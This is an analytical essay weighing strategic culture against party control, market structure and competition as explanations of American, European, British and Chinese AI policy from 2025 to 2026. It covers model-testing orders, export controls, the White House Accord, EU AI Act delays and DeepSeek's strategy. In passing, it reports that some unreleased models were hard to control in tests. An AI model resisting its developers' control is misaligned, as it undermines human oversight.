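The same president made the next reversal, so neither party control nor culture can explain it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's first year, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won by building and not "by hand-wringing about safety".

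Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have let companies submit their models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). But Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump shortly before the ceremony, and he called it off. He told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

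On 2 June, less than two weeks later, he signed an order that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical to the shelved draft. One difference, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), was that the government would now get access up to 30 days before release. The lobbyists had won a short delay and apparently a shorter review, but hadn't stopped the policy.

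Bureaucratic politics better explains the order's details. The Commerce Department wanted to keep control of model testing, the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves, and the Treasury was already leading much of the response to Mythos. No agency would have fought over this in 2025, when it had much less to gain. Under the signed order, the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers.

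On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and Altman wrote publicly that the government had asked for this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that releasing a frontier model now in effect requires the president's permission. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, but the events it lists support the description. Sacks had warned Trump in May that voluntary testing would turn into licensing, which it did within weeks.

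The proposed limit on American policy therefore did not hold. Americans have long accepted secrecy and control where national security is at stake, as they did with nuclear technology after 1945. A defender of the strategic culture account could cite this history, but the account would then allow both leaving companies alone and controlling what they release, so it would give almost no help in predicting which one the government will choose.

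### Zuckerberg's accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" but that set no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

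Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Four months earlier, Zuckerberg had helped delay government testing. Now he and other executives had a chance to write the rules themselves, as an explanation based on company interests would predict. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets them define the scope of their own oversight.

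Two pressures help explain why they acted in September. The industry had just been through what Basu calls its most alarming run of safety failures. Its leaders were also preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, according to Gold (2026) in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. A mild pact might prevent a strict law. Rivalry with China explains less here, although Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026).

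In December each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also aimed to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The promises remained voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

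The accord is the best American evidence for a cultural account. Presidents of different parties, with opposite views on regulation, both asked a handful of companies for voluntary pledges and outside testing. A prediction in 2023 that Washington would keep returning to such pledges would have been correct. But any president can also get pledges quickly without Congress. Separating habit from convenience would require a case in which Congress was ready to legislate on AI and the president still chose pledges.

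### Who used the China race argument?

Officials and executives cited rivalry with China for nearly all these decisions, so it seems to explain them all. But companies were using this argument before ChatGPT. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018, after a privacy scandal, Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes both episodes, and the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* also describes the second. By 2019 the institute had identified the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of an "AI arms race".

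Companies used the argument to oppose particular rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website telling Californians that SB 1047, a state bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the 2025 Action Plan and linked every proposal to China, including looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that Anthropic and Google also wrote about competition with China or the world in their submissions. But Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, while Nvidia used the race to argue for looser ones.

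There is less evidence that the argument changed minds. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. He has a reason to exaggerate his influence, and senators may already have believed in the race. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but gave other reasons, mainly that the bill covered only the largest models.

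Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI a grant and has close links with Anthropic, but its article criticizes both companies, which makes its account more credible. The article grew out of joint research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that American companies are mostly racing each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his work and compares the lobbying with earlier cases in which well-informed groups exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to gain. It also warns that China may start to race if enough people believe China is already racing.

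Strategic culture may still help predict which argument an American company will use in Washington, but it doesn't predict what the company will ask for. Lobbyists choose arguments that their audience already finds convincing, and the fear of losing to a rival superpower has moved Congress since the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

### Companies that share a country

American companies make safety choices within one national culture, mostly in the same few cities, but in May 2026 they split over government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, while the heads of Meta and xAI opposed it. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the September lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it.

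A company can reverse itself too. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause developing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that such a promise made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

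Market structure explains this well. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff, and the danger remains if its rivals carry on. If they all pause, none of them falls behind. A company can therefore drop a promise to stop alone and still support a joint slowdown, without changing its beliefs about the danger. Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in September 2026. In late November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported. Kaplan replied days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offering to collaborate but arguing that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game.

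The proposals may also reflect fear of what the companies had built. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) described unreleased models that had been hard to control in tests. A more cynical explanation is that a joint limit benefits whoever is ahead when it takes effect. A leading company in any country could have either motive.

Market structure doesn't explain everything Anthropic did. In the same month that it gave up the unilateral pause, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", essentially barring it from federal contracts. Anthropic wouldn't pause alone, perhaps because its competitors were moving so fast, but its organisational culture may explain why it accepted the loss of federal contracts.

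### European precaution

Europeans have a reputation for precaution, which means acting against a serious danger before scientists are certain about it. The European Union's treaties include the precautionary principle in environmental policy, and the usual example of European precaution is the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops. If this tradition carried over to AI, the EU would be expected to adopt binding rules early and not weaken them while the danger was uncertain or growing.

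The prediction did well early on. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law entered into force in August 2024. But the Commission also had an institutional reason to propose it. It has a small budget but great power to write rules for the single market, and one European law prevents 27 different national ones.

EU members that shared a precautionary tradition then disagreed about AI rules. France, which wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005, joined Germany and Italy in November 2023 in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models underlying many AI products. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young developers trying to catch up with American companies. Competitive position predicts this opposition better than the precautionary tradition, which would favor binding rules.

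The retreat went further in 2025. In February the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. In July executives of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, and in November the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Those rules had been due to apply in August 2026. The proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027, and longer for AI inside regulated products. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, which should have made a precautionary regulator less willing to delay.

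The Commission pointed out that the technical standards that companies needed were late. European leaders were also worried about falling behind economically, and Washington was threatening tariffs over digital rules. These pressures explain the timing better than any change in European attitudes to risk.

The European Union delayed its law, while Trump revoked Biden's order outright. That difference could reflect legal procedure rather than a cultural preference for precaution, since a president can cancel an order with a signature, but changing a European law requires the agreement of the Parliament and most member governments.

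Europe's precautionary tradition may also be weaker than its reputation. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues (2005) drew a random sample of 100 health, safety and environmental risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated them from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average, though there was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990. Europe was stricter on genetically modified crops, but people who cite them are choosing a case that doesn't reflect the average.

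### Britain from Bletchley to Manchester

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the European Union were among the signatories of a declaration warning that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also created an AI Safety Institute to test such models, but he said he wouldn't rush to regulate. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models and won the July 2024 election, but then delayed the bill. Party control was a good predictor of what Trump did on his first day, but it would have misled a forecaster in Britain.

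In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A few days later the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. The change came less than four weeks after Trump took office, and Britain's wish to stay close to the new administration explains the timing better than anything in British tradition does. The institute kept its main job, however. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, as Kahn reports, found it almost as capable as Mythos.

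Prime Minister Andy Burnham returned to the older language in November 2026. In a speech the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree to keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, and accept independent checks. Britain is to pursue the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

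Britain's missing AI bill fits a cultural account of the country as pragmatic and wary of grand legislation, but it also fits Britain's competitive position. The country's best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so a British law would have limited force over frontier models and might drive investment away. Hosting summits and testing other countries' models give the government influence it would otherwise lack, which explains why three prime ministers kept doing both. Events abroad and the diplomatic calendar explain when they changed their emphasis.

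### Which explanation got the timing right?

The table scores each change by its timing. This is a hard test for strategic culture, and a defender can fairly say that the theory was never meant to predict dates. The comparison also favors the rival explanations, because most of them were chosen for this report after the outcome was known. The exception is Trump's campaign promise, which made a dated forecast possible. The rows also overlap, because his election contributed to two of the changes and the growing power of AI models contributed to several more.

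| Change | What culture predicted | Best explanation of the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order, January 2025 | Continuity. Technological optimism fits the revocation but not the order | Party control |
| Trump adopts model testing, May–June 2026 | Continued reliance on promises | The new abilities of Mythos. Agency rivalry explains the details |
| The White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promises, which is right, but with no date | Company interests, after safety failures and before a possible Democratic Congress |
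| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause, February 2026 | Continuity | Market structure: competitors were not pausing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic propose joint pacing, late 2026 | Nothing definite | Fear of their newest models, and market structure |
| The EU moves to delay its AI rules, November 2025 | Rules stay or get stricter | Competitive position, with late standards and American pressure |
| Britain renames its institute, February 2025 | Continuity | A new American administration |
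| Britain proposes the Manchester Compact, November 2026 | International principles before law, but with no date | More capable models and the coming G20 presidency |

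## Testing the cultural account of China's AI strategy

Elections helped explain the reversals in Washington. China has had the same ruling party throughout and the same leader since 2012, which removes one alternative explanation and should make the influence of strategic culture easier to see. But writers on Chinese AI make two cultural claims with different implications.

One cultural claim is based on an encirclement tradition, in which leaders who grew up with stories of foreign humiliation want supremacy in AI so that nobody can coerce China again. Another is that a pragmatic tradition, often illustrated with the saying "crossing the river by feeling the stones", makes China prefer useful applications to AGI. The first claim predicts that China will race to build the most powerful AI, and the second predicts that it will leave that race to the Americans.

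Humiliation and pragmatism could motivate different Chinese officials, or matter at different times. But an analyst who accepts both explanations can use humiliation to explain why China built a giant data centre and pragmatism to explain why it didn't, so each explanation needs its own test.

### Self-reliance before and after the chip controls

China's drive for technological self-reliance cannot be only a response to American export controls, because it began long before them. The Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them on 7 October 2022. A Chinese science plan from 2006 already aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to 30% or less by 2020. In 2014 Beijing created a national investment fund for semiconductors, known as the Big Fund. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an AI plan. According to the OECD's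 *National New Generation AI Plan*, its goals were to draw level with competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and make China the primary centre for AI innovation by 2030.

This timing counts against the simplest supply-risk explanation, but less than it seems to, because the 2022 controls weren't the first. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for several Chinese supercomputers. In 2018 a ban on American parts nearly put ZTE, a large Chinese telecoms equipment maker, out of business, and Huawei faced similar restrictions from 2019. The 2006 target is harder to explain by supply risk, since Chinese companies could then buy most commercial chips freely. But planners also resented paying royalties to foreign patent holders, and a government can want a domestic industry for its profits.

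The 2017 AI plan, too, had causes that did not depend on a history of humiliation. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie two months earlier, and the Obama White House had published its own AI research strategy in 2016. Chinese technology companies were investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets (Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018), so the state was to some extent joining a commercial boom.

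The drive became more urgent after 2022. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), Paul Triolo compares the plan with its predecessor. The earlier plan, written before the main chip controls, treated semiconductors and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. The new one concentrates on breaking bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. ChatGPT was released between the two plans, so the chip controls can't explain the whole increase, but the new concern with bottlenecks is what we would expect if China's supply were threatened.

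Chinese planners promised "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets that phrase through an article in the Central Party School's journal that justified such measures by citing the American and European chip laws. The United States led the world in chip design and had no equivalent of China's "century of humiliation", yet in 2022 Congress approved about $50 billion to bring chip manufacturing home. If governments with very different histories all do this, China's chip drive isn't strong evidence that a distinctive strategic tradition shapes its policy.

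### When Washington loosened the controls

Beijing's response when it could buy American chips again is more informative. The Trump administration relaxed its controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. Beijing then limited imports to favour its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese AI developers were desperately short of computing power at the time. A government that cared only about catching up quickly would have let them buy every chip on offer.

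This is the best evidence for an encirclement tradition in Chinese AI policy, because it had a downside and the rival explanations predict it less clearly.

| Explanation | Self-reliance goals before 2022 | A stronger drive after 2022 | Limits on H200 imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encirclement tradition | Predicts them | Predicts it | Predicts them |
| Supply risk | Explains only those that followed earlier bans | Predicts it | Could go either way: stockpile the chips, or guarantee customers for local makers |
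| Industrial ambition | Predicts them | Explains part of it | Predicts them, since imports take sales from Huawei |

Industrial ambition explains China's behavior almost as well as a sense of encirclement does. The test was also imperfect, because Washington had loosened its export controls without ending them and could tighten them again. Any buyer has reason to be careful with a supplier that has cut it off before, whatever the buyer's culture.

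The limits of Beijing's push for self-reliance help separate the cultural explanation from industrial ambition. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, observes that Chinese leaders have pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware but haven't put the same pressure on their training methods. American companies accuse several of these developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Relying on American models for training is also a form of dependence, so an inherited fear of hostile powers should lead Beijing to discourage it too. Industrial ambition explains the difference better, because Chinese chipmakers gain when Beijing keeps Nvidia out, but no Chinese industry loses when a developer learns from an American model. A defender of the cultural account can answer that a developer keeps what it has copied,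 whereas a chip supplier can always stop deliveries. That is reasonable, although the developer will want to copy the next American model as well.

The import limits should therefore raise an analyst's probability that an encirclement tradition adds something to the other motives from 50% to perhaps 60%. The earlier illustration reached 78% because it assumed that governments without such a tradition would seldom behave this way.

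### Guarding models as well as chips

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on exports of Chinese AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' sources said the discussion covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law. In April, Chinese officials had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

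A siege mentality would explain all of this, but so would ordinary competition, since Washington had done something similar in June by placing export controls on Anthropic's strongest models.

The details of the policy that followed favour competition. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which is how Chinese developers sell to most foreign customers. The controls also exclude technology that is already public. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, which would let companies export almost as soon as they applied.

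Chinese officials protected the AI industry's sales and its preferred way of winning users. They reserved outright bans for a few technologies, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious software. If they had mainly feared a hostile power, they would probably have restricted open weights first, because nobody can take back a published model.

The same draft covers 12 solar technologies. China leads the world in solar manufacturing, so this is a small version of the test proposed in an earlier section, which looks at how China behaves where it is ahead. China guards its lead in solar much as the United States guards its lead in chips, which is what competitive position predicts for any country.

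### Grading the debate about AGI

Most claims about whether China is racing to AGI are untested, but part of the question was precise enough in early 2025 to check now. That spring, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic". It defined the disputed belief as the view that AI will probably surpass people in nearly all kinds of thinking within years rather than decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment.

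The Believer's case started with the Politburo, which in 2023 called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean AGI. Founders were more explicit. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek called AGI the company's destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Bank of China also promised a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. Alibaba planned to spend $52 billion on computing over three years, and its chief executive named AGI as the ultimate goal.

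The Skeptic replied that the same Chinese term can mean "general-purpose AI", and that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had explained it that way a few months after the Politburo meeting. Data centres planned under an industry ministry programme for "AGI" would have 1,024 graphics processors, while American companies were building clusters of around 100,000. Bank of China's funding was $28 billion a year and had to cover robots, drones and new materials as well as AI models. Apart from DeepSeek, which had taken no outside money, none of the main Chinese start-ups was valued above $3.3 billion.

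ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government, but said it would change that judgement if the state or major investors started to concentrate resources on AGI and talk about it differently. By contrast, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is combining the pursuit of AGI and the spread of AI applications into a single project. That may be right, but the claim is hard to test because spending on factory robots then counts as evidence of a race to AGI.

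In March 2026 China's legislature approved a Five-Year Plan that encourages work on several kinds of AI and "exploring" paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum, translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and notes that the government's work report for the year didn't mention it. Qian makes the best argument for reading it as AGI in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The plan names general-purpose large models separately in the next sentence, and the drafters would hardly have needed both terms if they had meant only versatile chatbots.

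Appearing in a five-year plan also gives the wording a new status. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant objects that the phrase has appeared in Chinese plans since 2017. Another replies that the 2017 document wasn't a five-year plan, and that five-year plans usually affect officials' promotions. Beijing has probably moved closer to the Believer's position, but "exploring" is a weak verb compared with the plan's many military metaphors about storming fortified positions.

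In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek hadn't confirmed the transcript. But an institutional investor in the company told 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that it was genuine. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line to AGI and treats products as by-products. He expects AI to learn continuously, then develop its own successors, and only after that master robots.

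Liang had reason to sound visionary while raising money, but he also told the investors that a full turn to commerce was still far off, which most of them presumably didn't want to hear. He also invested his own money. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round in June, and that roughly 20 billion yuan of it came from Liang. A national AI industry fund also took part, so the state now has a stake in a company that openly pursues AGI.

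Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, has described in detail how a model could improve itself by acting in the world, but he did so just before the company went public. Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot names AGI and globalisation as its goals, and that other Chinese developers discuss self-improving AI on their earnings calls. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously.

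| Claim from early 2025 | Record by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The government has no crash programme for AGI (Skeptic) | "Exploring" AGI enters the Five-Year Plan, but resources remain spread across many technologies | Right, by a smaller margin |
| Leading founders really want AGI (Believer) | Liang puts his own money behind the goal | Right about DeepSeek, plausible for Moonshot and Z.ai |
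| Start-ups that pursue AGI will struggle to raise large sums (Skeptic) | Investors put about $7 billion into DeepSeek in one round | Wrong |
| A shortage of chips, rather than of belief, holds China back (Believer) | Liang blames computing power for nearly every gap with America | Mostly right |

The last row needs explaining. Liang said that the largest foreign models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use only tens of billions. Training a model as large as the foreign ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which DeepSeek couldn't afford even with everything it had raised. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he put DeepSeek's computing power at about a twentieth of its American rivals'. So one Chinese developer clearly held the belief but didn't have enough chips to act on it.

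But Liang's figures leave out how China distributed its chips. According to the Skeptic, China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but scattered them among many small data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments rushed to build these centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether anyone would use them. State-owned companies and government agencies also tended to run their own servers instead of using cloud services, so China's rate of cloud use was about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. These choices made the shortage worse, because small, separate installations use chips less efficiently than large cloud providers do.

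Neither cultural claim fits this record well. The encirclement tradition, in its strong form, predicted a national race that hasn't taken place. The pragmatic tradition fits the government but not DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, was born and educated in China but shows little interest in applications. Even if Liang is an exception, his case matters because forecasts about frontier AI are largely about exceptional companies.

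What developers say is also a poor guide to what they do. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, which Chinese peers regard as purely commercial. In February 2026 the company reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code, without presenting this as a step towards self-improving AI. Automating software work is profitable whether or not a developer believes in AGI. An American analyst who searched Chinese documents for Silicon Valley's vocabulary would have missed this example.

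### How a shortage can shape a philosophy

Qian goes beyond the debate about intentions and asks why Chinese researchers imagine AGI as they do. People at the leading American companies usually expect AI to learn to do AI research, build a better version of itself, and repeat this faster and faster, all in software. Many Chinese researchers describe a different loop. A model learns from images and other sensory data as well as text, and forms a "world model", which predicts how an action will change its surroundings. A robot then performs the action, and the result becomes new training data. This loop is slower because it runs through the physical world.

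The contrast between Chinese thinkers who see mind, body and environment as one and Americans who want intelligence without a body seems to support a cultural account, but Qian proposes a more practical reason for it. If software that improves itself is the path to AGI, computing power decides the race and China is badly placed. If AGI depends on robots, China's factories and supply chains become an advantage, and a longer timetable gives its chipmakers time to catch up. Chinese researchers therefore have an incentive to develop the robot theory, and officials who want robots for a shrinking workforce have a reason to fund it.

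Qian also shows how such an idea reaches the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that act in the physical world, briefed a Politburo study session led by Xi Jinping. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising kinds of AI follows the terms Chinese scientists were already using.

The argument applies equally to Americans, who have plentiful chips, and Qian concludes that neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building. This usefully corrects writing that treats Silicon Valley's idea of AGI as neutral and only the Chinese idea as needing a cultural explanation. The United States also has an exception in Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes cars and is developing humanoid robots. He gives robots a much larger place in his predictions than most heads of American AI companies do.

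Qian's explanation has two problems. First, the idea predates the chip shortage. In the 1980s, by Qian's own account, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University pioneered Chinese research on robots that learn through their bodies. Scarce chips can't have created that school of thought, though they may have helped it win funding and attention later. Second, Liang is as short of chips as anyone, yet according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked transcript, he considers world models irrelevant to higher intelligence and expects self-improving software to come before capable robots, much as the Americans do.

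A chip shortage makes some ideas more attractive without determining what anyone believes, and Qian allows that sincere conviction probably developed alongside the constraint. The explanation can still be tested if Chinese developers get enough chips in the next few years. More of them should then start to talk like Liang. If they still insist that intelligence needs a body, conviction explains more of their position than Qian suggests.

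### AI+ and the appeal of applications

The Chinese government's main AI policy, "AI+", aims to put AI into manufacturing, science, health care and most other parts of the economy. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* gives its targets for adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. People who believe China has a pragmatic tradition cite AI+ as evidence.

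The policy has a closer precedent, though, in "Internet+", a campaign the government launched in 2015 that promised to do the same for the economy with the internet. Officials who had run one such campaign knew how to run another, and a percentage target is easy to pass down to provinces and ministries. This habit of the planning bureaucracy could be called organisational culture, but it can be explained without reference to Confucius or Deng Xiaoping.

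Market structure explains why the policy suits the industry. Chinese developers earn little from chatbots at home, and too many of them are chasing the same customers, so a campaign that pushes hospitals and factories to adopt AI gives them new buyers. In DigiChina's forum, Charles Sun of Yale describes incentives that include a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing and subsidies that have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. Such incentives make following the state's wishes the cheapest option. Limited computing power also favours a focus on adoption, since a company that can't train the largest model can still make a smaller one cheap to run.

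But the chip shortage can't be the original reason for the focus on applications. In December 2017, nearly five years before the main controls, China's industry ministry published a three-year AI plan to speed up advanced manufacturing (translated into English by Triolo and Kania in *Translation*). That focus could reflect a pragmatic tradition. It could also reflect that an industry ministry wrote the plan, in a country where manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the economy, compared with a tenth in the United States.

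The pragmatic account has a more basic weakness. A pragmatist does whatever seems to work, so the account predicts that China will pursue applications while they bring results, and AGI as soon as it seems likely to bring better ones. The account could predict something else only if pragmatism meant a lasting dislike of distant and uncertain projects. The Five-Year Plan contradicts that reading, because it also backs nuclear fusion, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces.

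### Why Chinese companies give their models away

According to Brookings, Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The sequence of events suggests that this happened mostly because of competition, though some observers attribute it to a tradition of sharing or to a Party plan to capture the world's developers.

In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model so cheap to run that it set off a price war. Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free the same day. When prices are that low, a developer loses little by giving the model away and gains users who might otherwise never try a latecomer's product. Sun adds that when computing power is scarce, it makes sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency.

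Baidu is the clearest case because it reversed its position on open models. It was among the first Chinese companies to offer a chatbot, and in 2024 its founder, Robin Li, argued publicly that closed models were better and that open ones made little commercial sense. DeepSeek's R1 became a worldwide success in January 2025. In February, Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free and release the weights of its next main model, which it did in June. A cultural preference for openness can't explain this reversal, since Baidu's country and founder stayed the same.

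American companies have followed the same logic. Meta published its Llama models while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed and publish smaller ones. In China, Alibaba and ByteDance now have both open and closed models. If market structure is the main reason companies publish their models, the Chinese companies that get ahead should publish less of their best work, more because they want to charge for it than because of government export limits.

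DeepSeek is the hardest case for this explanation, since Liang says the company will publish even its strongest models. He gave the investors a commercial reason. If a task costs DeepSeek one yuan of computing, it would charge about seven, because Liang aims to recover the cost of his equipment in ten months, which he equates with a profit of about six times cost. He guesses that an outside company running the same model less efficiently might spend 20 yuan on the task. That company could undercut DeepSeek if it charged 100 yuan, but not if it charged seven. Publishing the weights therefore costs DeepSeek almost nothing as long as its prices stay low.

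But the same figures suggest DeepSeek could charge much more than seven yuan before outsiders became a threat. Liang told the investors that doubling the price would hardly reduce use. Rival Chinese models might take some of those customers. But Liang also said he wasn't trying to maximise profit, and that a company that tried to keep the gains of AI for itself would end up on the wrong side of history. He seems to mean it. Market structure explains why DeepSeek can afford an open model, and Liang's beliefs help explain why it doesn't charge more.

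Those beliefs may have little to do with China. Feng links the transcript's popularity to a culture that values humility and discipline, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* compares Liang's view of AI to Daoist philosophy. But Liang himself told the investors that the manager he most admired about 20 years ago was Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, and that Welch had been right about one thing, the importance of a company's vision. He also admires Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. An analyst who picks a tradition after reading the transcript could therefore attribute Liang's views to either Daoism or American corporate idealism. Liang also accuses Z.ai, which works in the same culture, of publishing its models only because it has to.

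### What culture adds

In early 2025, a forecaster could have predicted that China would produce cheap and efficient models and more open weights, and that its government would prefer applications to an expensive race it was likely to lose. The forecaster would have needed to know only that the country was short of advanced chips, had too many AI companies and trailed the United States. Knowing about the strength of Chinese manufacturing would have added the interest in robots. Knowing about the pragmatic tradition would not have improved any of these forecasts.

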